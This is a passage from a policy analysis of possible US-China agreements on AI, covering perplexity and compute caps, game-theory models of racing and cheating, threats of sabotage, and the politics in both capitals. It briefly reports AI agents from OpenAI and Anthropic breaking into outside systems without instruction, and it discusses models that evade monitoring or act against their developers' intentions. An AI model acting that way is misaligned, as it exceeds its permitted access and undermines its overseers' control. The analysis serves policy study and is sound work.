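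Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability, p, to each piece of text that comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p over all the pieces, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for every developer's models.

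A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the measure part of a broader plan. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, OpenAI's leaders reason that even a well-behaved system may be beyond human control if people cannot understand it. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the company had not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, saw this as a fancy way of saying there were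 no limits.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems.

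A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly reports that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have held back little of the progress made in that time.

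Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able. The crudest method is to train a model never to produce the letter Z, which makes its perplexity infinite because it gives zero probability to correct text containing that letter. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and expect subtler tricks, which only skilled auditors with access to the training code and data could catch.

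His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

A perplexity limit would still have some use despite these objections. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models of equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov is not certain that the result also holds for closed models, but if it does, a limit could cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Larsen and colleagues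 favor such a limit as one part of a larger scheme, but warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If rival countries made such an agreement, the first to leave could use those methods to advance very quickly.

A treaty would also need scores that both countries could compare. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and in different units, so even their published curves can't be compared directly. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a common test, but it would be harder to find a third party that both governments trusted with unreleased models.

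Kaplan would add other measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the danger more closely, but they would be hard to write into a treaty. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, the measured American lead grew although the models had not changed. A limit tied to such an index could likewise tighten or loosen without any change in the models. To measure AI's contribution to research, auditors would have to work inside the companies, as Anthropic plans to allow at its offices. Chinese and American companies would be very reluctant to admit auditors from the other country on those terms.

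Compute is easier to count because it depends on chips and buildings, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cap of 10²⁷ operations would not have affected them. Negotiators would have to keep lowering a compute cap as methods improved, so a workable agreement on limits needs a procedure for revising them.

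### The subjects compared

The first five subjects could each start as an exchange of information or a parallel promise, but neither country would abide by caps or a halt without good evidence that the other was doing the same.

| Subject | What each side gains | What each side gives up | Need for checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | Some secrecy about failures and abilities | Low |
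| Human control of military decisions | Less risk of a war started by software | Almost nothing on nuclear weapons; speed in other operations | Low for nuclear weapons, where both want the rule anyway; high for strict rules on other forces |
| Keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals | Protection from attacks and epidemics that cross borders | Little for refusals; for China, some open-weight releases | Moderate; easier for open models than closed ones |
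| Shared testing methods | Better tests; for the United States, safer Chinese models | Some knowledge of how its tests work | None for an exchange; high if tests are compulsory |
| Security of model weights | Less theft by criminals; for the United States, less by China if Beijing keeps its word | Money and convenience; possibly some espionage | High, and inspections could expose defenses |
| Caps on capability or compute | Time to improve safeguards; a slower rival | For the United States, part of its lead; for China, the chance to overtake | Very high |
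| Halt to superintelligence | Protection from loss of control and from domination by the other | The largest prize in the competition | Very high, including checks on research |

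## Testing whether each side would gain by keeping its word

Neither country has much to gain by breaking a nuclear weapons promise that it wanted to keep anyway. An agreement to limit AI development is harder to keep, because a side that secretly continued could overtake the other or extend its lead. Game theorists analyze such temptations by giving each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a side values it. The payoffs below are illustrative, since nobody knows exactly how Washington or Beijing would value these outcomes.

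### Two games

Suppose each country must either stop developing more capable AI or keep racing. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China stops, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by stopping. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. The United States therefore does better by racing, whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both stopped.

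Now suppose that racing is so dangerous that even a country racing alone gets only 2.

| Stag hunt | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, each country does best by stopping if the other stops, and by racing if the other races. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. An agreement in this game needs no punishments, but each side must be confident that the other will stop. With these payoffs, stopping is the better choice for a country that thinks the other is more likely than not to stop.

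*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, works out which beliefs lead to which game. Let W be the value of winning the race, D the harm from a catastrophe, and p the probability that the winner loses control of its AI and causes one. If both sides stopping is worth zero, racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p is greater than W/(W + D). Above that threshold the game is a stag hunt, because each side does better by stopping if the other stops. The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 50 percent if the two are equal in size.

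Fear of losing the race does not affect this threshold, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. It does make a country want more assurance before it stops. One reader of the post objected that leaders might value winning very highly, for example if they expected superintelligence to save them from aging and death, which would raise the threshold.

Both governments' estimates of the risk also have to be above the threshold. If the threshold is 10 percent, and the American president puts the risk at 5 percent while Xi puts it at 20 percent, the president would race even if China stopped. Xi, expecting this, would race too.

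### What the race models assume

Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma almost by assumption. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus some fraction of its rival's. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that hurts both countries, so no amount of danger could make stopping worthwhile in the model.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early formal model of the race. In it, developers choose how careful to be. Care slows them down, so a developer can win by skimping on safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that, in this model, knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely. They also summarize Katzke and Futerman's argument that racing to become more secure is self-defeating, because the race raises the risk of a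 great-power war and of losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, as in the stag hunt. Their conclusion holds only if both governments take these dangers as seriously as Katzke and Futerman do.

In Roussel and colleagues' own model, one country can be ahead of the other. A country that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If both governments consider catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause only if the other pauses too. If they fear it less still, they race, especially if they are nearly level. In another case, the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. American officials have most reason to worry about this case, because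 the United States is ahead.

The paper argues that the room for a moratorium looks small now but is growing because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Its evidence is mostly polls and open letters, which reveal little about what Trump or Xi believes. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

These models also treat each country as a single player. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies instead, and finds that above a certain number of competitors, they race to build AGI even when they expect that reaching it will leave them worse off. Each government would therefore have to control its own companies before it could offer the other government anything.

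### How quickly a side must catch cheating

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement can last if the two sides face the same choice repeatedly. Let T be the payoff from cheating, R the payoff from mutual restraint, and P the payoff from mutual racing. Let d be the weight a government puts on the next period compared with this one. Suppose each side keeps its word until it catches the other cheating, and then races permanently.

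An honest government gets R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If the other side needs k periods to discover cheating, a cheater gets T for k periods and P from then on. That adds up to [T(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏP]/(1 − d). Honesty pays at least as well when R ≥ T − dᵏ(T − P), or

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the prisoner's dilemma above, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If d is 0.9 per quarter, each side must be able to catch cheating within six quarters, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. If cheating were worth 9 instead of 5, the limit would be two quarters. A president who expects a successor to abandon the agreement has a lower d. With d at 0.8 and T still at 5, the limit is three quarters.

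Some conduct agreements would easily meet such a deadline. If a company published the weights of a forbidden model, the breach would be public the same day. A secret training run is much harder to find, so the deadline matters most for a limits agreement.

### False alarms and decisive leads

The formula assumes that each side can tell cheating from honest progress. Suppose a Chinese company releases a surprisingly strong model during a halt. Washington might not know whether the company trained it before the halt, improved an old model by permitted means, or cheated. A 5 percent chance each quarter that a false alarm ends the agreement has the same effect as lowering d from 0.9 to about 0.86. The deadline for catching real cheating then falls from six quarters to four, because a government that keeps its word can expect less future benefit from the agreement.

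Uncertainty may be more useful before the two sides sign than after. In Roussel and colleagues' model, moderate uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. After signing, uncertainty becomes a problem because each side needs to know whether the other has stopped.

The formula also assumes that punishment will still harm the cheater when it comes. If a cheater needs only four quarters to gain a lead that nobody can challenge, the threat of being caught in the fifth won't deter it. The other side must then detect the breach and respond within four quarters, whatever the formula gives. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares agreements by how much the first side to defect would improve its chance of winning.

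In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) shows that this deadline can shrink during the agreement. Gan models a 36-month pause, the same length as the three-year window, in which the follower starts six months behind the leader. A follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch the paused leader, because it has less left to copy as it closes the gap. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that complied for 24 months and then cheated would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

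The less time the follower needs to catch up, the more the two sides must spend on monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring is no longer worth its cost to them after month 18.9. Halving that cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could start only if monitoring were cheaper.

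This partly supports McGuire's wish for a larger American lead, since a country further behind needs longer to catch up, but it also has less to gain from cooperating. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control, rather than half, after an open race, Gan's agreement would fail after 10.8 months.

Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the months are not forecasts. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as defeat, although in Gan's own simulation the original leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced stage first. A pause that ends before a cheater could catch up is safer than a long one, and this lesson depends less on the exact numbers. Two governments that distrust each other might begin with a six-month pause and renew it only after an inspection.

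Greater danger can make an agreement harder to enforce. Under Gan's harsher assumptions, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leading country would then rather stay paused than resume racing if the other cheated, so its threat to resume would not be credible until about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents another model. It is about two companies, but they think it might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, AI becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Lasting restraint is impossible if the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β). If the rate is above (1 − g)α, restraint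 can last however slowly each side learns of the other's progress. Between these limits, restraint generally lasts only if each side discovers the other's hidden models soon enough, because a cheater keeps whatever lead it builds before then. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

Fast detection can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that can each stop for good at any time, without knowing whether the other will ever stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each company prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Governments could reduce this problem by setting a single date by which both companies must stop.

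### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way to restrain a rival without relying on its promises, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating to cyberattacks and then strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat is realistic because large data centers are hard to hide, companies' security is lax and chip supply chains are fragile. They expect the threat to give states a reason to accept inspections, and doubt that wary rivals would agree to a halt without a way to stop violations.

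In the prisoner's dilemma above, if a sabotaged cheater gets 1 instead of 5, sabotage must succeed at least half the time to make honesty the better choice. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty to halt superintelligence, raises doubts that sabotage would succeed that often. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably hit only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them.

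Delaying a cheater's victory through sabotage can still deter cheating, but only if the delay is long. Suppose the cheater gets 1 per quarter until it wins and 5 per quarter afterwards. If d is 0.9, the delay must last at least seven quarters to make cheating not worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with MIRI about when to act. They would treat fully automated AI research as a red line, and think the step from there to superintelligence would take months or years, long enough to respond. MIRI considers that line dangerously late, and warns that companies could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. It also finds the plan circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to make the threat, but would need the threat to get the inspections. It prefers earlier lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in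 data centers. Drawing the lines there would make the threat similar to an enforced agreement on limits.

Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, object that halting a program costs a country about as much as having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may do little to make a country halt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less risky methods. Critics also fear a strike based on faulty intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an AI race creates this danger with or without their plan. That is true, but a policy of sabotage would also give a nervous government a ready justification for attacking too soon.

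### Whether a lead would be decisive

The case for cheating or sabotage depends largely on the belief that a lead in AI can settle the contest. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes conflicting expert views of the dangers. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In the collection, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival, because the rival could use decoys, isolated networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, a country that cheated would still be open to punishment.

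Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. A government that expects its rival to gain an advantage large enough to disarm it may attack first, even if that expectation is wrong. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners. Kreps's argument is hard to apply to secret programs, since racing hard gives each side more reason to hide what it has.

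The country ahead in AI could try to reassure its rival that it would not use its advantage to dominate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this as a signaling game, in which the leading country hopes to avoid a preventive attack by showing that it can be trusted. But a country with bad intentions has every reason to make the same promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts more weight on making a country resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough and keep developing its own AI. Better defenses on both sides would make cheating less rewarding. If they cut the payoff from cheating from 5 to 4, the time allowed for catching a cheater would rise from six quarters to ten.

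## Winning support in Washington

The president, several departments, Congress and a few companies all influence what the United States would accept, although the game models treat it as a single player. Trump matters most, because he can make a political commitment to Xi without anyone else's approval.

### What Trump has said

ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that on September 13, days after Amodei had called for a slowdown, Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics. He argued that winning the race would help with the risks. NPR's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026) quoted him blaming "negative forces" for predicting things he said would not happen. On September 22, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Roytburg reported.

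Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". According to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026), he added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice, which prosecutes federal crimes. Xi, however, said that day that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

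By September 26, both governments had announced the incident channel. On September 29, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. He thought working together would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones (Alper and Rozen, 2026, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). "We're leading now over China and everyone else," he said.

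Trump's tone softened after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress on November 3. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS in an interview broadcast on November 8, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). But he argued that China had no such rules, and he did not want American ones to leave the United States in "a deep second position". China has actually required companies to register public chatbots with the government since 2023. Trump had already conceded the need for some regulation in September, so the change was smaller than the headlines suggested, but he now also said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

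In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good. That day he also told the APEC leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Benton reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

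These statements are more consistent than they look, because Trump objects to anything that would slow American companies down but has let his officials agree to things that would not. Neither the incident channel nor a promise to keep humans involved in major military operations would slow them down, and a negotiator could probably count on his support for more agreements of those two kinds. His support for compulsory safety tests before release is doubtful, because his executive order of June 2026 leaves developers free to decide whether to submit their most capable models for government review. He has opposed a cap on development every time the subject has come up.

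Trump's use of the word "guardrails" is poor evidence that he supports anything more. In September he used it to mean prosecutors, who act after someone has broken the law. The United States can have guardrails of that kind without an agreement with China, so an official who hears him endorse guardrails should ask which rule he means and get the answer in writing.

### Who speaks for the administration

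Bessent leads the talks and has made the most developed case for them. In May he told CNBC that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted the two countries would be talking if China were. He planned to put American best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). That argument may persuade Republicans who worry about losing the lead, but it is a bad one for Beijing, which would be adopting its rival's rules from a position of weakness.

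Bessent would need the cooperation of Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, which decides which chips China may buy and houses CAISI. During the Beijing summit, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Bessent, the chief American negotiator, said he knew nothing about the approvals and that such decisions were up to Commerce. He was therefore in no position to ask China for something in return. The two departments later publicly disagreed about chip restrictions. After Shenzhen, Bessent played down the dispute, saying officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", AsiaOne reported.

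Pete Hegseth's Pentagon would have to carry out any promise about military AI. Hegseth was in Beijing in May and later called conversations about guardrails "productive between two strong countries". But he added that "it's also our job to run the fastest" (Mitchell, 2026, *Hegseth*). He could accept Bessent's loose version of the Shenzhen understanding without changing much. A rule requiring approval of each strike would affect his department directly, and nothing he has said suggests he would support one.

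No department can settle a text without the president. The White House published the September announcement, and its website lists "Lead the World in SI" first among his priorities, ahead of the economy and national security (*ICYMI*, 2026). The chief of staff controls access to him, and an hour after the November 8 interview, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace Susie Wiles in that job, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview*. He had suggested in the interview that other senior officials might leave. The talks depend heavily on Bessent, and his departure would probably set them back by months.

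### What Congress could do

In May, the news site Semafor asked three senators about the planned talks, and their answers did not follow party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, was the most supportive. He wanted a dialogue on "parameters" so that there would be "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was not opposed but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he would be "very wary", because he doubted that China was trustworthy and thought intellectual property theft was likely. Three senators are a tiny sample, and they spoke before the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems without being told to. The new Democratic majority favors regulation, but it may not favor an agreement, because some Democrats distrust Beijing about as much as they distrust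 the companies.

The election also removes two Republicans from the posts that gave them the most power over AI bills. Mike Johnson, who said in September that "we do not need a moratorium" and warned of losing the race to China, will stop being House speaker in January. Ted Cruz, who took part in the stalled Senate talks on regulation and hoped to revive them after the election, will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

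The Democrats will still need Republican votes for most laws. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and lost at least seven, so the Democrats should have 54 or more. They need 60 votes to end debate on most bills and 67 to override a veto. Trump can therefore block nearly any AI law he dislikes. He does not need Congress to make a political commitment, though a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

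Congress could help most by making American promises easier to keep. Federal review of new models is voluntary, so Washington cannot now assure Beijing that every American developer will submit to it. A law requiring tests before release would let American negotiators offer mandatory testing in a conduct agreement, and it would remain in force after Trump left office. Congress could also pay for more technical staff at CAISI. Committees could call Bessent to testify about what Xi accepted in Shenzhen, which would put the American account on the record.

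Congress may find it easier to block an agreement than to help one, because it can attach conditions to spending bills that a president is reluctant to veto. Since 2011, for example, a clause in the yearly spending laws has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval. A similar clause for CAISI would end any exchange of testing methods. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says several bills already before Congress would limit sales of advanced chips to China. If they passed, no president could offer those chips as part of a deal.

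Some members of Congress want to go much further than the administration in limiting AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban is likely to become law while Trump, who has called fears for humanity's survival a "hoax", can veto it. The bill shows that an agreement to limit AI would have advocates in Washington. But a law that bound only American companies would give away a concession the United States could otherwise trade for Chinese restraint, unless Congress made the law conditional on China adopting the same limits.

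### What the public wants

In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 2026, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Fifty-five percent said it would be good to slow AI development, Alper and Rozen reported. So at least 18 percent were worried but did not say that a slowdown would be good.

Neither result mentions China, so both are of limited use to a negotiator. Trump and Johnson argue that China would take advantage of a slowdown, not that a slowdown is bad in itself. A respondent who favors a slowdown may be picturing the whole world slowing down, or only American companies. Support for the two would probably differ greatly once an opponent brought up China.

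A poll could separate these views by randomly dividing its sample into three groups. It would ask the first whether the United States should slow AI development, the second whether it should do so if China agreed to slow down too, and the third whether it should do so even if China refused. The difference between the second and third groups would measure how far support depends on Chinese participation. The poll could then ask the second group again, adding that each country's inspectors could check the other's data centers. This would test support for terms closer to those of a real agreement to limit AI development.

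Concern about AI was also unusually high in September. The poll followed the reports of rogue agents and came days after Trump publicly dismissed the companies' warnings. Support for a slowdown could rise further after another incident or fall after a year without one.

### What the companies want

The leading American developers disagree with each other. Amodei told the UN Security Council on September 23 that "no nation can manage this alone". According to Roytburg, he proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Earlier that month he had described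 AI development as "walking a narrow middle path", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). OpenAI later proposed shared limits on capability.

Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, told the council that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. When OpenAI's models hacked his company over the summer, the safeguards on closed American models kept his staff from using them for defense, so they used an open Chinese model. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in closed ones. Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification would be easiest for a few rich companies. That is a good reason to examine the details of Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals, but it does not show that the companies are wrong about the danger.

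Executives have access to Trump. Altman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Apple's Tim Cook were expected at the state dinner for Xi in September, Stan reported. On September 29 Trump had lunch with the heads of several AI companies, then joined them in taking questions from reporters. The transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026) records that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke for about a minute and a half each, while Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman spoke for a combined total of about a minute.

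The companies that want restraint have access but not much influence over the president. When they asked for more oversight in September, he pushed back at once (Scripps News, *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*, 2026). He insisted that AI would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, 2026). The companies may have had more success with his officials. Bessent called Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "very good partners" in May, and the incident channel resembles what Amodei and Altman requested at the UN. Private advice might have prompted it, but their speeches cannot have, because Bessent had met He Lifeng three days earlier.

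Nvidia wanted something different and has had more tangible results. Huang went to Beijing with Trump in May, around the time the government cleared Chinese buyers for the H200. Nvidia's influence has since declined. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules in November, and by then Huang was no longer Nvidia's chief executive.

### The case against an agreement, and the replies

Opponents worry most about losing the American lead. Johnson's warning about the race concerned domestic rules, which would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. An agreement that bound both would avoid that problem if China kept it, but Trump applied the same reasoning to governing AI jointly with Xi. His objection has some merit against a fixed ceiling, since American companies would reach it first. It has little force against incident alerts or a rule about military decisions, because neither would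 slow AI laboratories down. Bessent made this argument after Shenzhen, saying that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

Some opponents also think talks help Beijing by making it look respectable and discouraging Washington from responding to what China does. Harding warns that a stable relationship could constrain the United States while Chinese pressure continued, and wants Washington to judge China by its actions. He points to China's slow purchases of soybeans after the May summit, and doubts that guardrails without enforcement or verification would restrain Beijing. Supporters such as Kim answer that the two most powerful countries need a baseline relationship whatever they think of each other. China also gains respectability when Washington refuses to talk. Xi looked like the more responsible leader in September partly because Trump had just said he wanted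 to leave AI alone.

Harding's evidence also gives supporters an argument for negotiating soon. He quotes analysts who think Chinese AI companies will no longer be short of compute in 24 to 36 months, and concludes that the United States should keep its chip controls. Counting from the date of his paper, the shortage would end between September 2028 and September 2029, inside the three-year window. If the analysts are right, and if Bessent is right that China is talking because it is behind, American negotiators will have more leverage in 2027 than under the next president.

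## Winning support in Beijing

Xi faces no opposition party and no term limit, so he can commit China for longer than Trump can commit the United States. He has publicly warned about losing control of AI, a danger that Trump plays down. But China's leaders have talked about keeping AI under control much more than they have required Chinese companies to do so. Many Chinese analysts also suspect Washington of using safety proposals to hold China back.

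### What China's leaders have said

On July 17, 2026, Xi spoke in person at Shanghai's World AI Conference for the first time. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also wanted governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

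In DigiChina's collection of specialists' comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. In January he had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders.

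It is hard to tell how much he meant by it. Chinese officials use "controllable" for several things, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal ran an essay in which human control seemed to include preserving people's judgment and power, a broader worry than AI escaping from its developers. Still, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed a change of emphasis, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing.

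In the same speech, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, probably a reference to American export controls. He also encouraged open source. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded that Beijing was not ready to give up open models, but expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If she is right, China would accept a requirement to test models more readily than a general ban on publishing weights.

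Like Xi, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang has raised the subject. Ding, a member of the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, warned at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted countries to discuss rules under the United Nations, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

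### Binding rules and voluntary ones

Speeches by top leaders guide Chinese officials and companies but create no legal duties. China does have binding rules on AI, mostly about services and content.

| Measure | Binding? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, August 2023 | Yes | Providers of public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register |
| Labeling rules, September 2025 | Yes | Companies must label AI-generated content |
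| Revised Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Yes, but the AI clause is general | The state promises to support AI and to monitor its risks |
| AI companion rules, 2026 | Yes | Companies may not offer AI partners to minors |
| AI export controls, October 2026 | Yes | Restrict exports without ending open-weight releases |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated September 2026 | No | Advises developers on risks, including loss of control |

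The last three rows draw partly on the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers the companion rules, and *AI Safety in China* lists the export controls and the third version of the framework.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guides work on the framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second version was not binding but could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Scholars have also drafted comprehensive AI laws, and in April 2026 a group at Nanjing University became the third to publish one, but the government has preferred to update existing laws. Zhang Linghan, the lead author of an earlier draft, argues that this is a change of method and not a retreat, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

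None of these measures caps how capable a model may become. The registration system would be useful for a conduct agreement because it already lets the government stop a company from launching a public chatbot. But it mostly checks for political and other banned content, so regulators would have to add tests for dangerous abilities. They might also have to extend the system to companies that publish a model's weights without running a public service in China.

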